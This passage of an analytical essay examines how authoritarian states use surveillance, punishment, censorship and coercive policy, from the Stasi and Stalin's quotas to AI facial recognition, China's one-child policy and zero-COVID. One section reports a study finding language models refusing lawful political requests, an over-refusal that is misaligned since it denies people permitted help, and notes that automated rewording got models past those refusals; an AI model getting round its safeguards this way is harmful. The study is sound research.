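Singapore is an even more impressive case. The same party has governed since 1959, and income per head has risen from about $500 in 1965 to one of the highest levels in the world. Its leaders paid officials well and let an anti-corruption bureau investigate ministers. They also accepted some checks from outside. The economy depended on foreign firms that could leave, and litigants could appeal some court cases to judges in London until the early 1990s. Singapore is also a single city, so a prime minister can check the quality of its housing in person.

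We could recommend autocracy on this evidence only if we had a way to choose leaders like Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, in advance. Mobutu Sese Seko took power in Congo in 1965, the year Singapore became independent, and ruined the country over the next 32 years. Citizens could not easily remove either man. *Leader Value Added* notes that people justify famous autocrats partly by pointing to fast growth, but a country can grow quickly under a leader for reasons that have little to do with him.

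### How long dictatorships last

The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, according to work by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, summarised in Democracy Digest. They attribute much of this increase to digital tools for censorship and surveillance, and find that autocracies that use these tools face a lower risk of protest.

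This evidence is about how long rulers hold power, not how well they steer. Some of the increase may have happened even without rulers getting better at staying in power. Suppose five dictatorships last 5 years each and five last 25, for an average of 15. If the short-lived kind stops appearing, the average rises to 25, though no regime has become stronger. Something like this may have happened after the Cold War, when coups became rarer and many weak dictatorships collapsed.

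The most durable dictatorships often began in violent revolutions. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that radical revolutions provoke wars with domestic and foreign enemies, and that regimes that survive these wars become unusually strong. Their leaders stick together, their armies and police are loyal, and the regimes have destroyed the churches, landowners and rival parties that might have organised opposition. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, and the communist regimes in China, Vietnam and Cuba are still in power. Regimes that survived such wars may have been stronger to begin with, so the wars may explain less of their strength.

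These regimes have also survived failures that would probably have brought down an elected government. The Chinese regime survived the famine of 1959–61, and the Cuban regime survived the early 1990s, when the economy shrank by about a third after Soviet aid ended. Strong control over rivals and soldiers gave their rulers time to recover from mistakes, but it also let them continue failing policies.

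In *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026), the historian Stephen Kotkin says he thinks outsiders overrate authoritarian regimes. He grants that they can put vast resources into ambitious national projects, but says corruption, cronyism and overreach leave them incapable in many other ways. In his view, they need cash more than they need growth. A ruler with oil to sell can pay his police while the economy stagnates, so he has less reason to correct policies that hurt ordinary people. This helps explain how a badly run regime can last a long time.

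Kotkin also argues that dictatorships are prone to sudden collapse, especially when a ruler dies. The evidence for this is weaker. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. Officials who have done well under a ruler usually have good reason to agree on a successor.

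## What surveillance, punishment and censorship achieve, and at what cost

A badly run regime can last for decades if it stops its opponents before they organise. It can watch people to identify its opponents, punish some to frighten the rest, or censor what people write so that opponents cannot find one another. Before computers could help, this took an enormous number of people.

### What spying cost East Germany

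*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, together about one in 75 of the population. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi used the informers' reports to keep suspected critics out of university or block their promotion, and the suspects' families often got into trouble too.

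Spying can also do harm that does not appear in the police budget. People who have learned that any colleague might be an informer have reason to avoid strangers, and much of an economy depends on strangers trusting one another. To measure this harm, Lichter and his co-authors compared counties on opposite sides of district borders. The East German government made the laws for every district, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border. They then used a survey that had followed the same people since 1990, and grouped those people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

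After reunification, people from the more heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers less and took less part in politics. On average, active informers made up 0.38% of a county's population. An increase of 0.14 percentage points in that share lowered a person's income by €84 a month and raised the proportion of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

These estimates assume that neighbouring districts did not differ in other ways that mattered, but a district with a zealous Stasi chief may, for example, have had an equally zealous party secretary. The total harm could also be larger, because the method misses any harm that spying did equally everywhere. The measured losses came after 1990, when the rulers who had ordered the spying were gone, so a ruler who cares only about staying in office has no reason to consider them.

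The Stasi's effect on the regime's hold on power is harder to judge. East Germany had no mass uprising between 1953 and 1989, but the Berlin Wall and Soviet troops were part of the reason.

### Stalin's arrest quotas

The Stasi went to great trouble to learn who its opponents were, but Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, often did not. In July 1937, NKVD Order 00447 set quotas for how many "anti-Soviet elements" each region should arrest. The quotas totaled about 269,000 people, of whom about 76,000 were to be shot. Regional officials asked for higher quotas, and Moscow usually agreed. By the end of the operation in November 1938, the police had sentenced about 767,000 people and shot about 387,000 of them.

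Like the factory managers with targets in roubles, the police were judged on what their superiors could count, so quotas rewarded the number of arrests over their accuracy. Suppose a region had to arrest 1,000 enemies. An officer who found the only 50 real conspirators would be 950 short, while one who tortured 1,000 farmers into confessing would meet his target. In practice, the police filled their quotas largely from lists of people with a suspect past, such as priests and farmers whom the state had once classed as rich.

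Paul Gregory, Philipp Schröder and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that such killing could be rational for a ruler who valued only his own survival. If he believed that one in twenty people in a group was an enemy but could not tell which, he might have people in the group killed even though he knew most of them were innocent. By this argument, a ruler with better information would kill fewer people, which fits Greitens's finding that violence fell in Taiwan after the government unified its security services.

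### Looking for ten people in a million

AI might provide that better information. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that it cannot do so reliably for a whole population, because serious opponents are rare. Suppose software scans a million people, ten of whom are plotting against the government, and correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of harmless people. It will probably flag all ten plotters, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged will be a plotter.

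The police can then ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or pursue them, which wastes their time and angers thousands of families. The government can make the software flag only the most suspicious cases, but then it will miss more plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better AI will not remove it, since more computing power does not change how rare plotters are.

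That claim is too strong, because the number of false positives depends on the error rate, and a second check can reduce it enormously. If every check is 99% accurate and makes its errors independently of the others, the results are:

| Number of checks a person must fail | Plotters flagged | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

After two checks, the police would have about 110 people to investigate, including nearly all the plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that having people review every alert creates a bottleneck. But AI could also do much of the reviewing by reading the messages and travel records of all 10,000 people.

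But the checks are unlikely to be independent. A man who leaves his phone at home and pays in cash might be plotting or having an affair, and almost any software will flag him as suspicious. If the second check also wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless people flagged by the first for reasons like this, about 1,100 remain, and if it flags half of them, about 5,000 remain. No number of checks can detect plans that people have not yet made, and many people who join a protest decide to only when they see the crowd.

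People also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists painted their faces. Chinese internet users invent code words and move to private chats. Software trained on earlier behaviour misses these changes until someone retrains it. But an opposition group that avoids phones and public posts will find it hard to recruit.

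The police can also avoid the problem of rare events by searching a smaller group. Suppose a known organiser has 1,000 contacts, 50 of whom are helping him. The same software would flag nearly all 50 helpers and only about ten harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much more useful when the state already has a suspect. In 2019, for example, surveillance in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man protest. Their argument therefore applies mainly to finding unknown opponents among millions of people, and a regime can repress many people without doing that.

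### Why a regime may not need to be accurate

Even the system that flags 10,000 harmless people could frighten off plotters, because joining a plot raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%. That increase matters to someone deciding whether to join, even though almost everyone else on the list is innocent.

The government does not have to punish everyone on the list either. If *p* is a plotter's chance of punishment, *q* is a harmless person's chance, *F* is how bad the punishment is and *b* is what a person gains by joining, he stays out if

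(p − q)F > b

Suppose the police can jail only 100 of the 10,010 people flagged, and pick them at random. A plotter then has about a 1% chance of going to prison, while a harmless person has a 0.01% chance. The plotter's risk is enough to deter anyone who dreads prison at least about a hundred times as much as they want to join the plot. Rare punishment can therefore discipline a whole society at little expense if it is harsh and people know about it. But jailing these 100 people would not remove the plotters, since nearly all the prisoners would be harmless.

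The formula also shows why arrest quotas were a poor deterrent. When police shoot a priest who has done nothing, *q* rises and obedience protects people less. A regime that wants to deter people with little effort has to leave the obedient mostly alone, so it needs some accuracy in choosing whom to punish, though far less than it would need to catch every plotter.

In Kuran's account, people wait for others who are bolder to speak out before they do, so a few arrests can have a large effect if they remove those bolder people. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) adds that a ruler can publicise a few representative arrests and hide the rest, because a long list would show the public how many opponents he has.

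The fear that surveillance creates may fade, however. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe official boasts about all-seeing AI as a bluff that stops working once people see the system fail. Deterrence that relies on few punishments also depends on most people obeying. If the police can punish 100 people a month, a rule-breaker's risk of punishment is one in ten when 1,000 people break a rule that month and one in 10,000 when a million do.

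### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial-recognition AI reduces unrest in China. Local police buy more of it after protests, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make it look as if the software causes protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They checked whether weather that usually goes with more unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more AI. They used records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 and of nearly three million government contracts.

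An increase of one standard deviation in a local police force's stock of AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, so the result is not just due to some local governments liking new technology. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers afterwards and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. This kind of surveillance seems to save labour, whereas East Germany needed one informer for every 120 people.

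Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so the police forces that made them may also have changed in other ways that reduced unrest. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result. The estimate is also imprecise, and in the simplest version it falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Beraja and his co-authors do not claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI. Their evidence is the best available on the narrower question of whether the police can prevent some local protests.

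They also found that repression could help an industry. Within two years of their first police contract from an area with high unrest, firms were producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. The contracts give firms money and government data, which they can use to develop other products. The economic costs of the Stasi's informers may therefore be a poor guide to those of digital surveillance.

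Xu studied how Chinese police use the information they collect. The Golden Shield Project connected databases of residents to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and later to street cameras. The government introduced it in stages, so Xu could compare counties that already had part of the system with counties that did not. After the first phase, counties in areas that had finished it early spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the method. For the second phase, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties with the new camera systems detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13.

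Welfare spending also grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from merely dissatisfied people has to keep everyone content, for instance with pensions and health insurance. Once he can identify the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If so, better information for the ruler leaves citizens worse off. But the spending data end only two years after the first phase, so the evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on arrests. The difference in arrests had also disappeared by 2017. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, and Xu could not tell which.

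The surveillance system's travel alerts probably make China harder to govern well. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the software alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. Some local officials were already intercepting petitioners, and the software makes it easier for them to keep bad news from the capital.

### Iran's cameras and the uprising of 2026

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair, an offence much more common than plotting. These women were easy to find. According to police figures that Amnesty International published in July 2023, the police sent almost a million warning texts in about two months over women seen in cars without a headscarf, and confiscated about 2,000 cars.

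False positives were a minor problem here because so many women were breaking the rule that most alerts could be correct. The authorities struggled to punish them all. They confiscated only about one car for every 500 warnings, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the law in public.

In January 2026 millions protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The government put the protests down with live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though Novak (2026), in *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests*, says it was still uncertain in July. In September a United Nations mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN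 mission says* (2026).

Surveillance in Iran had failed to prevent a mass uprising, and the regime depended on armed men willing to fire on crowds. This is consistent with the Chinese evidence, which concerns much smaller protests. Nobody knows how many earlier protests Iran's surveillance prevented, or whether the uprising would have come sooner without it. But the case suggests that digital control works best while most people still obey, and that a regime may turn to mass killing if they stop obeying.

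### What censors remove

A regime loses less by keeping people from organising than by shooting them afterwards. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after the posts appeared, then later checked which ones were gone. Censors had removed about 13%. They often left up harsh criticism of the government, but tended to remove posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, even when those posts supported the government.

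In an experiment published in 2014, the three researchers then wrote their own posts, submitted them to 100 sites, and found the same pattern. They also set up their own social media site in China and learned from the software supplier's support staff how censorship worked.

This pattern makes sense for a ruler who wants to know about discontent without letting the discontented meet. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) argued, however, that much of the surviving criticism came from consultations in which the government had asked for comments. The original posts also date from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power, and censorship has become stricter since. The evidence that censors prioritize stopping protest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they tolerate criticism.

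Censorship can work even when it is easy to get around. In an experiment with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave some of the students free software for reaching blocked websites. About half of these students never used it, and almost none of the others used it to read foreign news. The researchers then paid some students for several months to answer quizzes about stories in the foreign press. Many kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They came to know more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy.

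So the students could change their minds, but few looked for information that might change them. People who have never read a free press may not know what they are missing. A government can therefore control what most people know without blocking all foreign information, as long as it makes foreign news slightly inconvenient to reach and domestic entertainment plentiful. The experiment does not show how the students would behave in a crisis, when they would have more reason to look.

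Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many rulers now rely on manipulating information instead of on terror. Such a ruler persuades the public that he is competent, and bribes or silences the smaller group who know better. By their classification, 60% of dictators who took power in the 1970s ruled mainly by fear and 13% by spin. Among those who took power in the 2000s, fewer than 10% ruled by fear and 53% by spin.

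A spin dictator pays less for police and prisons, but he needs a public that mostly believes him, which is hard to maintain during a long economic slump or an unpopular war. He can also return to ruling by fear. Vladimir Putin, one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples of a spin dictator, closed most of Russia's remaining independent media and jailed many more critics after invading Ukraine in 2022.

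### Does repression spoil the data that AI learns from?

Software that censors posts learns from examples of what people write. If people are afraid to write what they think, it has few examples of real dissent to learn from, so the more a government represses, the worse its tools of repression should become. Eddie Yang calls this the digital dictator's dilemma.

Yang tested the idea by training AI to censor Chinese social media posts under different amounts of existing censorship and repression. The AI became less accurate as these increased. Its accuracy fell furthest during crises, when people suddenly wrote what they really thought, producing posts unlike most of its training data. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped because people there openly discuss what Chinese users avoid.

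That last finding weakens the dilemma. Today's large language models are trained on text from all over the world, which includes plenty of criticism of the Chinese government even if its own citizens are afraid to write any. The models can often detect dissent in wording that no domestic censor has seen. The dilemma should remain stronger for anything that can be learned only from local data, such as how many people in one city are angry enough to protest next week.

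### Censorship inside language models

A government can also influence what AI will help people to write. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten language models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request came in three versions, which differed only in their place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the four leading Chinese models and four leading American ones refused:

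| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to write one for Chinese cities, directing the user to official channels instead.

The refusals partly follow the pattern that King, Pan and Roberts found among human censors. The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help with organising people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government.

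But the models were less selective than a ruler might want. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, even though three of the four could tell the difference. When the researchers asked those three to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, they correctly labelled such criticism as non-organising 95% of the time. Their developers may be cautious, since a company has more to fear from one forbidden answer than from many needless refusals. Liu and colleagues point out that a ruler who wants to learn about grievances loses information when models refuse these requests.

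The restrictions are also easy to evade. An automated search for different wordings got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. As with the students in Beijing, this may matter little if most people give up after the first refusal. About 23% of the Chinese-language answers avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% of the English ones, so counting only refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

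Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, but the experiment does not show that the law caused the refusals. The American models, which no Chinese regulator controls, were also more cautious about China, though much less so. Training data and general safety training may both contribute. The cause matters for users abroad because many widely used open models are Chinese. Restrictions trained into a model affect everyone who downloads it, while a filter on the developer's own online service doesn't affect people who run the model elsewhere.

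### Surveillance by democracies, and AI in activists' hands

Democracies also watch their citizens, and the same arithmetic applies when they look for rare threats. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk to look for terrorists. The following year a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

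The outside checks did work in this case, but only after a leak, when the programme had been running for more than a decade. Courts can also correct surveillance. Glukhin, the protester whom surveillance identified in the Moscow metro, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but the ruling sets a precedent for countries still under it.

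Activists use AI against governments too. In 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist living in the United States, demonstrated software that matched masked riot police to their photographs on social media. Such software can misidentify people, just as police software can, and expose an officer who was never there. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists in the country had AI-generated presenters read the news so that the police could not tell from a broadcast who had reported it.

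Governments still have more money, data and computing power than activists. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that activists often depend on AI that a foreign company runs on its servers. The company can raise its prices or cut off access, and activists who send it their plans could be in danger if the data reached their government. They can avoid these risks by running an open model on their own machines, but many open models come from companies in authoritarian countries, and activists cannot easily check what those companies have trained them to refuse.

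## Whether governments can change how people live

Most people never join a plot or a protest, so a regime that only wants to stay in power can leave them largely alone. Many governments also want couples to have more children or fewer, teenagers to spend less time on screens, or a whole city to stay indoors. These goals are hard tests of a government's ability to steer people, because millions have to behave differently, often at home, where officials cannot easily see them.

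### Romania's ban on abortion

In October 1966 Ceaușescu's government banned abortion for most women through Decree 770, aiming to raise the birth rate. Abortion had been Romanians' main form of birth control, with about four abortions for every live birth. The decree exempted women over 45, women with at least four children, and some others, such as rape victims. The government also restricted contraceptives. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation’s Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) describes how the government enforced the ban. The secret police investigated suspected abortions, courts jailed medical staff who performed them, and couples still childless after two years of marriage paid extra tax. Working women who missed a monthly gynaecological examination could lose their pension and medical care.

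The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates lasted her whole life. In Romania, it rose from 1.9 to 3.6 within about a year, according to Horga, Gerdts and Potts in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*. Then women found smuggled contraceptives and illegal abortionists, and the rate fell to 2.9 in 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s.

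Maternal deaths doubled from 85 per 100,000 births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, and unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169. The rate halved within a year of the decree's repeal. Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026) found no solid source for the common estimate that 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions, but its own calculation from births and death rates gave about 9,500. Köksal and her co-authors cite unofficial estimates that parents abandoned 150,000 to 200,000 children or left them in institutions, which were filthy and short of staff.

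The yearly rate can exaggerate how much family size changed. A woman who planned a second child for 1972 might have one by accident in 1967 and then avoid a third. Births in 1967 go up, but she still has two children. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) therefore looks at how many children women had over their lifetimes, and finds no sizable lasting rise in Romania relative to Bulgaria.

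Stone (2026) disagrees in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, which compares Romania with several neighbours and accounts for how many of her fertile years each woman had spent under the decree. The generations most exposed to it had more children than the same generations in any of the other countries. *Does Abortion Liberalisation Accelerate Fertility Decline?* cites an earlier estimate by Cristian Pop-Eleches of about half a child more per woman. A comparison with Bulgaria alone is weaker evidence than one with several countries, so the decree probably did raise lifetime births.

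Force may not have been the only cause, however. The government also increased payments and tax breaks for parents, and Stone notes that the rate of fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970, even though mothers of four could still get a legal abortion. Ceaușescu got some of what he wanted, but only while the decree lasted. The fertility rate fell to 1.4 within about four years of its repeal, during a severe economic crisis.

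### China's limits on births

In the 1970s China's government tried to reduce births through its "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which told couples to marry later, leave longer gaps between births and stop at two or three children. The fertility rate fell from about 6 to 2.75 over the decade. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) summarises work by Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues, who compared provinces that began the campaign at different times. They attribute 30.6% of the fall before 1980 to the campaign. They also estimate that it led to about 180,000 "missing girls", mostly because parents who wanted a son neglected or killed their daughters.

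The one-child policy, which began in 1979, was much harsher. In the early 1980s doctors sterilised nearly one in four Chinese women, according to *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”* (Goodkind, 2019). City parents could lose their jobs for having an extra child, and too many births in an area could end a local official's career. Yet the fertility rate hardly fell during the 1980s.

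Researchers disagree about what would have happened to China's birth rate without the one-child policy. In *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) compared China with a weighted average of other countries whose births had followed a similar path until 1979. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on births beyond that of the milder campaign before it. Goodkind objects that South Korea, which was developing far faster than China, made up three-quarters of this average. He also argues that births would have rebounded in the 1980s without the policy. The government was breaking up the collective farms, which had made pregnancies easy to monitor, and farmers now needed children to support them in old age. If so, fertility may have stayed flat because the policy was holding it down.

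Comparing groups within China avoids having to model a hypothetical China without the one-child policy. Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi (2025) compared the Han majority with ethnic minorities, most of whom could legally have a second child. Stanford SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades* reports that by 1990 about 67% of Han women had at least two children, against 78% of similar minority women. Among all women, the share had fallen by 28.7 percentage points since 1982, so the 11-point gap accounts for about 38% of the fall. If Han family size was already falling faster than minority family size for other reasons, the policy explains less of the fall than this.

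China's one-child policy had about twice as much effect in cities as in the countryside. The state employed most city workers and ran the good schools, so they had a great deal to lose by disobeying. Farmers had less to lose and more need of a son. Rural resistance was so strong that in 1984 the government began letting many farmers have a second child if the first was a girl. *Counting the cost* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the policy prevented 50 million births and left China with 21 million excess males.

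The Indian state of Kerala shows that births can fall as quickly without force as with it. Amartya Sen noted that its fertility rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 between 1979 and 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. Kerala had unusually good health care and schooling for girls, so other poor places could not have copied its result quickly. India's national government did use force after Indira Gandhi suspended elections and civil liberties in 1975. Officials with quotas to fill sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, many against their will. Gandhi held an election in 1977 and lost, and the next government abandoned compulsion, while China kept its one-child limits until 2015.

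### Trying to raise births again

China allowed couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives the official figures since then:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births (millions) | 10.62 | 9.56 | 9.02 | 9.54 | 7.92 |

The rise in 2024 coincided with the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. The birth rate in 2025 was the lowest since records began in 1949.

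China now pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) puts the cost at about 110 billion yuan in 2026 and says 28 provincial-level regions have moved to make hospital births free. The subsidy began in mid-2025, too late to have much effect on that year's births. But Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026) reports that marriages fell by about 7.5% in the first half of 2026, and few Chinese women have children outside marriage.

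The Chinese Communist Party has not been able to persuade couples to have a second child, though it once stopped millions from having one. A single sterilization can prevent all of a woman's future births, while raising a child takes her and her family many years of work. Romania's experience suggests that force could raise births for a while, but China has not tried anything as brutal as Romania's Decree 770.

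Democracies have not solved the problem of low fertility either. According to *Can fertility return to replacement levels?*, Geruso and Spears found that women's average lifetime births had fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries and had not recovered to 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable, in any of them. South Korea spent heavily on encouraging births for almost two decades, but its fertility rate still fell to 0.72 in 2023. Subsidies can have smaller effects on births. Stone thinks they work if governments keep them in place for at least 20 years, and cites France. According to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*, nobody knows whether universal and generous support would bring births closer to the number people say they want.

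### Children's games and social media

In August 2021 China's government ordered companies to let under-18s play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A rule from 2019 had allowed 90 minutes on most days. Companies had to check players' names and identity numbers against official records, and Tencent, the largest, used facial recognition to catch children using adults' accounts.

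Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Much of that fall is probably real, since the rule was strict and Tencent could block accounts directly. But a child using a grandmother's account counts as an adult unless the software detects this, and Tencent had a strong incentive to show the government good results.

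David Zendle and colleagues (2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested the 2019 rule with independent data covering 7 billion hours of play. They found no fall in heavy play, which they defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week. Accounts were 14% more likely to show heavy play after the rule began, but this was below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change. Their data did not include players' ages, so more play by adults could have hidden a fall among children. The data also covered only part of the games industry and ended before the stricter rule of 2021. The study is therefore good evidence that the 2019 rule did not transform Chinese gaming, but it provides little evidence about whether children played less.

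Australia has tried something similar with social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law punishes companies that fail, but not children or their parents. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed children before the ban and again three months after it began. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. But 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Some of this was legal, since children can still watch videos without logging in. Reuters' *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (2026) adds that most children used social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it.

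eSafety mainly blamed weak age checks by the platforms, and the government responded by threatening them with larger penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, describes a bill in June to raise the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand companies' board minutes and internal emails. In December the responsible minister said that tougher penalties had made platforms lock out more teenagers, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026). TikTok became the first company to receive a fine, for allegedly hindering an investigation, AAP's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026) reports.

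China probably achieved more compliance than Australia did in the first months of its policy, because China had an identity system that companies could check, and those companies could not risk defying the government. But Australia has much better evidence about its policy, because its regulator asked children about it and published the disappointing results.

### Zero-COVID

On 23 January 2020 China's government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people where COVID-19 had first spread. Over the next three years it tried to stop every outbreak with lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code could lose the right to travel or leave home.

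China's COVID-19 policy worked very well at first. Using China's death registries, Jiangmei Liu and colleagues (2021) found that mortality outside Wuhan was slightly lower in the first three months of 2020 than a year earlier. China's economy grew that year while most others shrank. But local officials had made the start of the epidemic worse. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about the virus.

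Officials could also use health codes for other purposes. In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze people's savings after a corruption scandal. Depositors planned to travel there to protest, but many found that their codes had turned red. City investigators later said that officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red, and five officials were punished. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such abuses, along with false alarms that people could not appeal, turned frustration with the rules into anger at the government.

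The Omicron variant spread so easily that the Chinese government had to lock down more cities for longer, including Shanghai for two months in 2022. In late November a fire in a locked-down part of Ürümqi killed ten people, and many people in China believed that the restrictions had trapped the victims. Crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which let them protest without writing anything forbidden. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. Economic strain and the spread of Omicron had already made the policy hard to sustain, so the White Paper protests probably affected when it ended more than whether it ended.

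The government had not prepared for this. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Officials could lock down a city, but they had been reluctant to force vaccines on old people, many of whom feared side effects and saw little danger while the virus was rare. In July 2022, Beijing announced a vaccine requirement for entering public venues, then dropped it within days after complaints.

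Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died in the two months after the restrictions ended. They had to infer this from university obituaries and internet searches, and their range is 0.7 to 4.4 million. The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths.

Even so, China did better than many democracies. The estimated 1.87 million deaths come to about 1,300 per million people, while the United States had reported more than 3,000 per million by then. New Zealand did better than both, with about 500. Like China, it closed its borders and used strict lockdowns, but it vaccinated more than 90% of adults before letting the virus in. South Korea, which never had a national lockdown, had about 650. These figures are not fully comparable, because China's is an estimate of all excess deaths while the others are reported COVID deaths.

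Strict orders were not enough where people could not follow them. Peru's elected government sent soldiers to enforce one of the earliest lockdowns in Latin America. But many Peruvians lived on each day's earnings and had no refrigerator, so they kept going to crowded markets, and Peru ended up with the highest reported Covid death rate in the world. Authoritarian government did not guarantee obedience either. Russia approved a vaccine before any other country, but by October 2021 only about a third of Russians were fully vaccinated.

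Trust may explain more of these differences than the type of government does. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another more, but no such link with democracy. Trust could partly reflect other strengths, such as honest administration, but it plausibly makes people more willing to get vaccinated and to tell contact tracers the truth.

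### Social credit

China's social credit system is a loose collection of databases and blacklists run by different agencies, and most of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes, honour contracts and meet safety rules. In 2018 the American vice-president, Mike Pence, called it "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Many foreigners believe that it gives every citizen a score, but no such national score exists.

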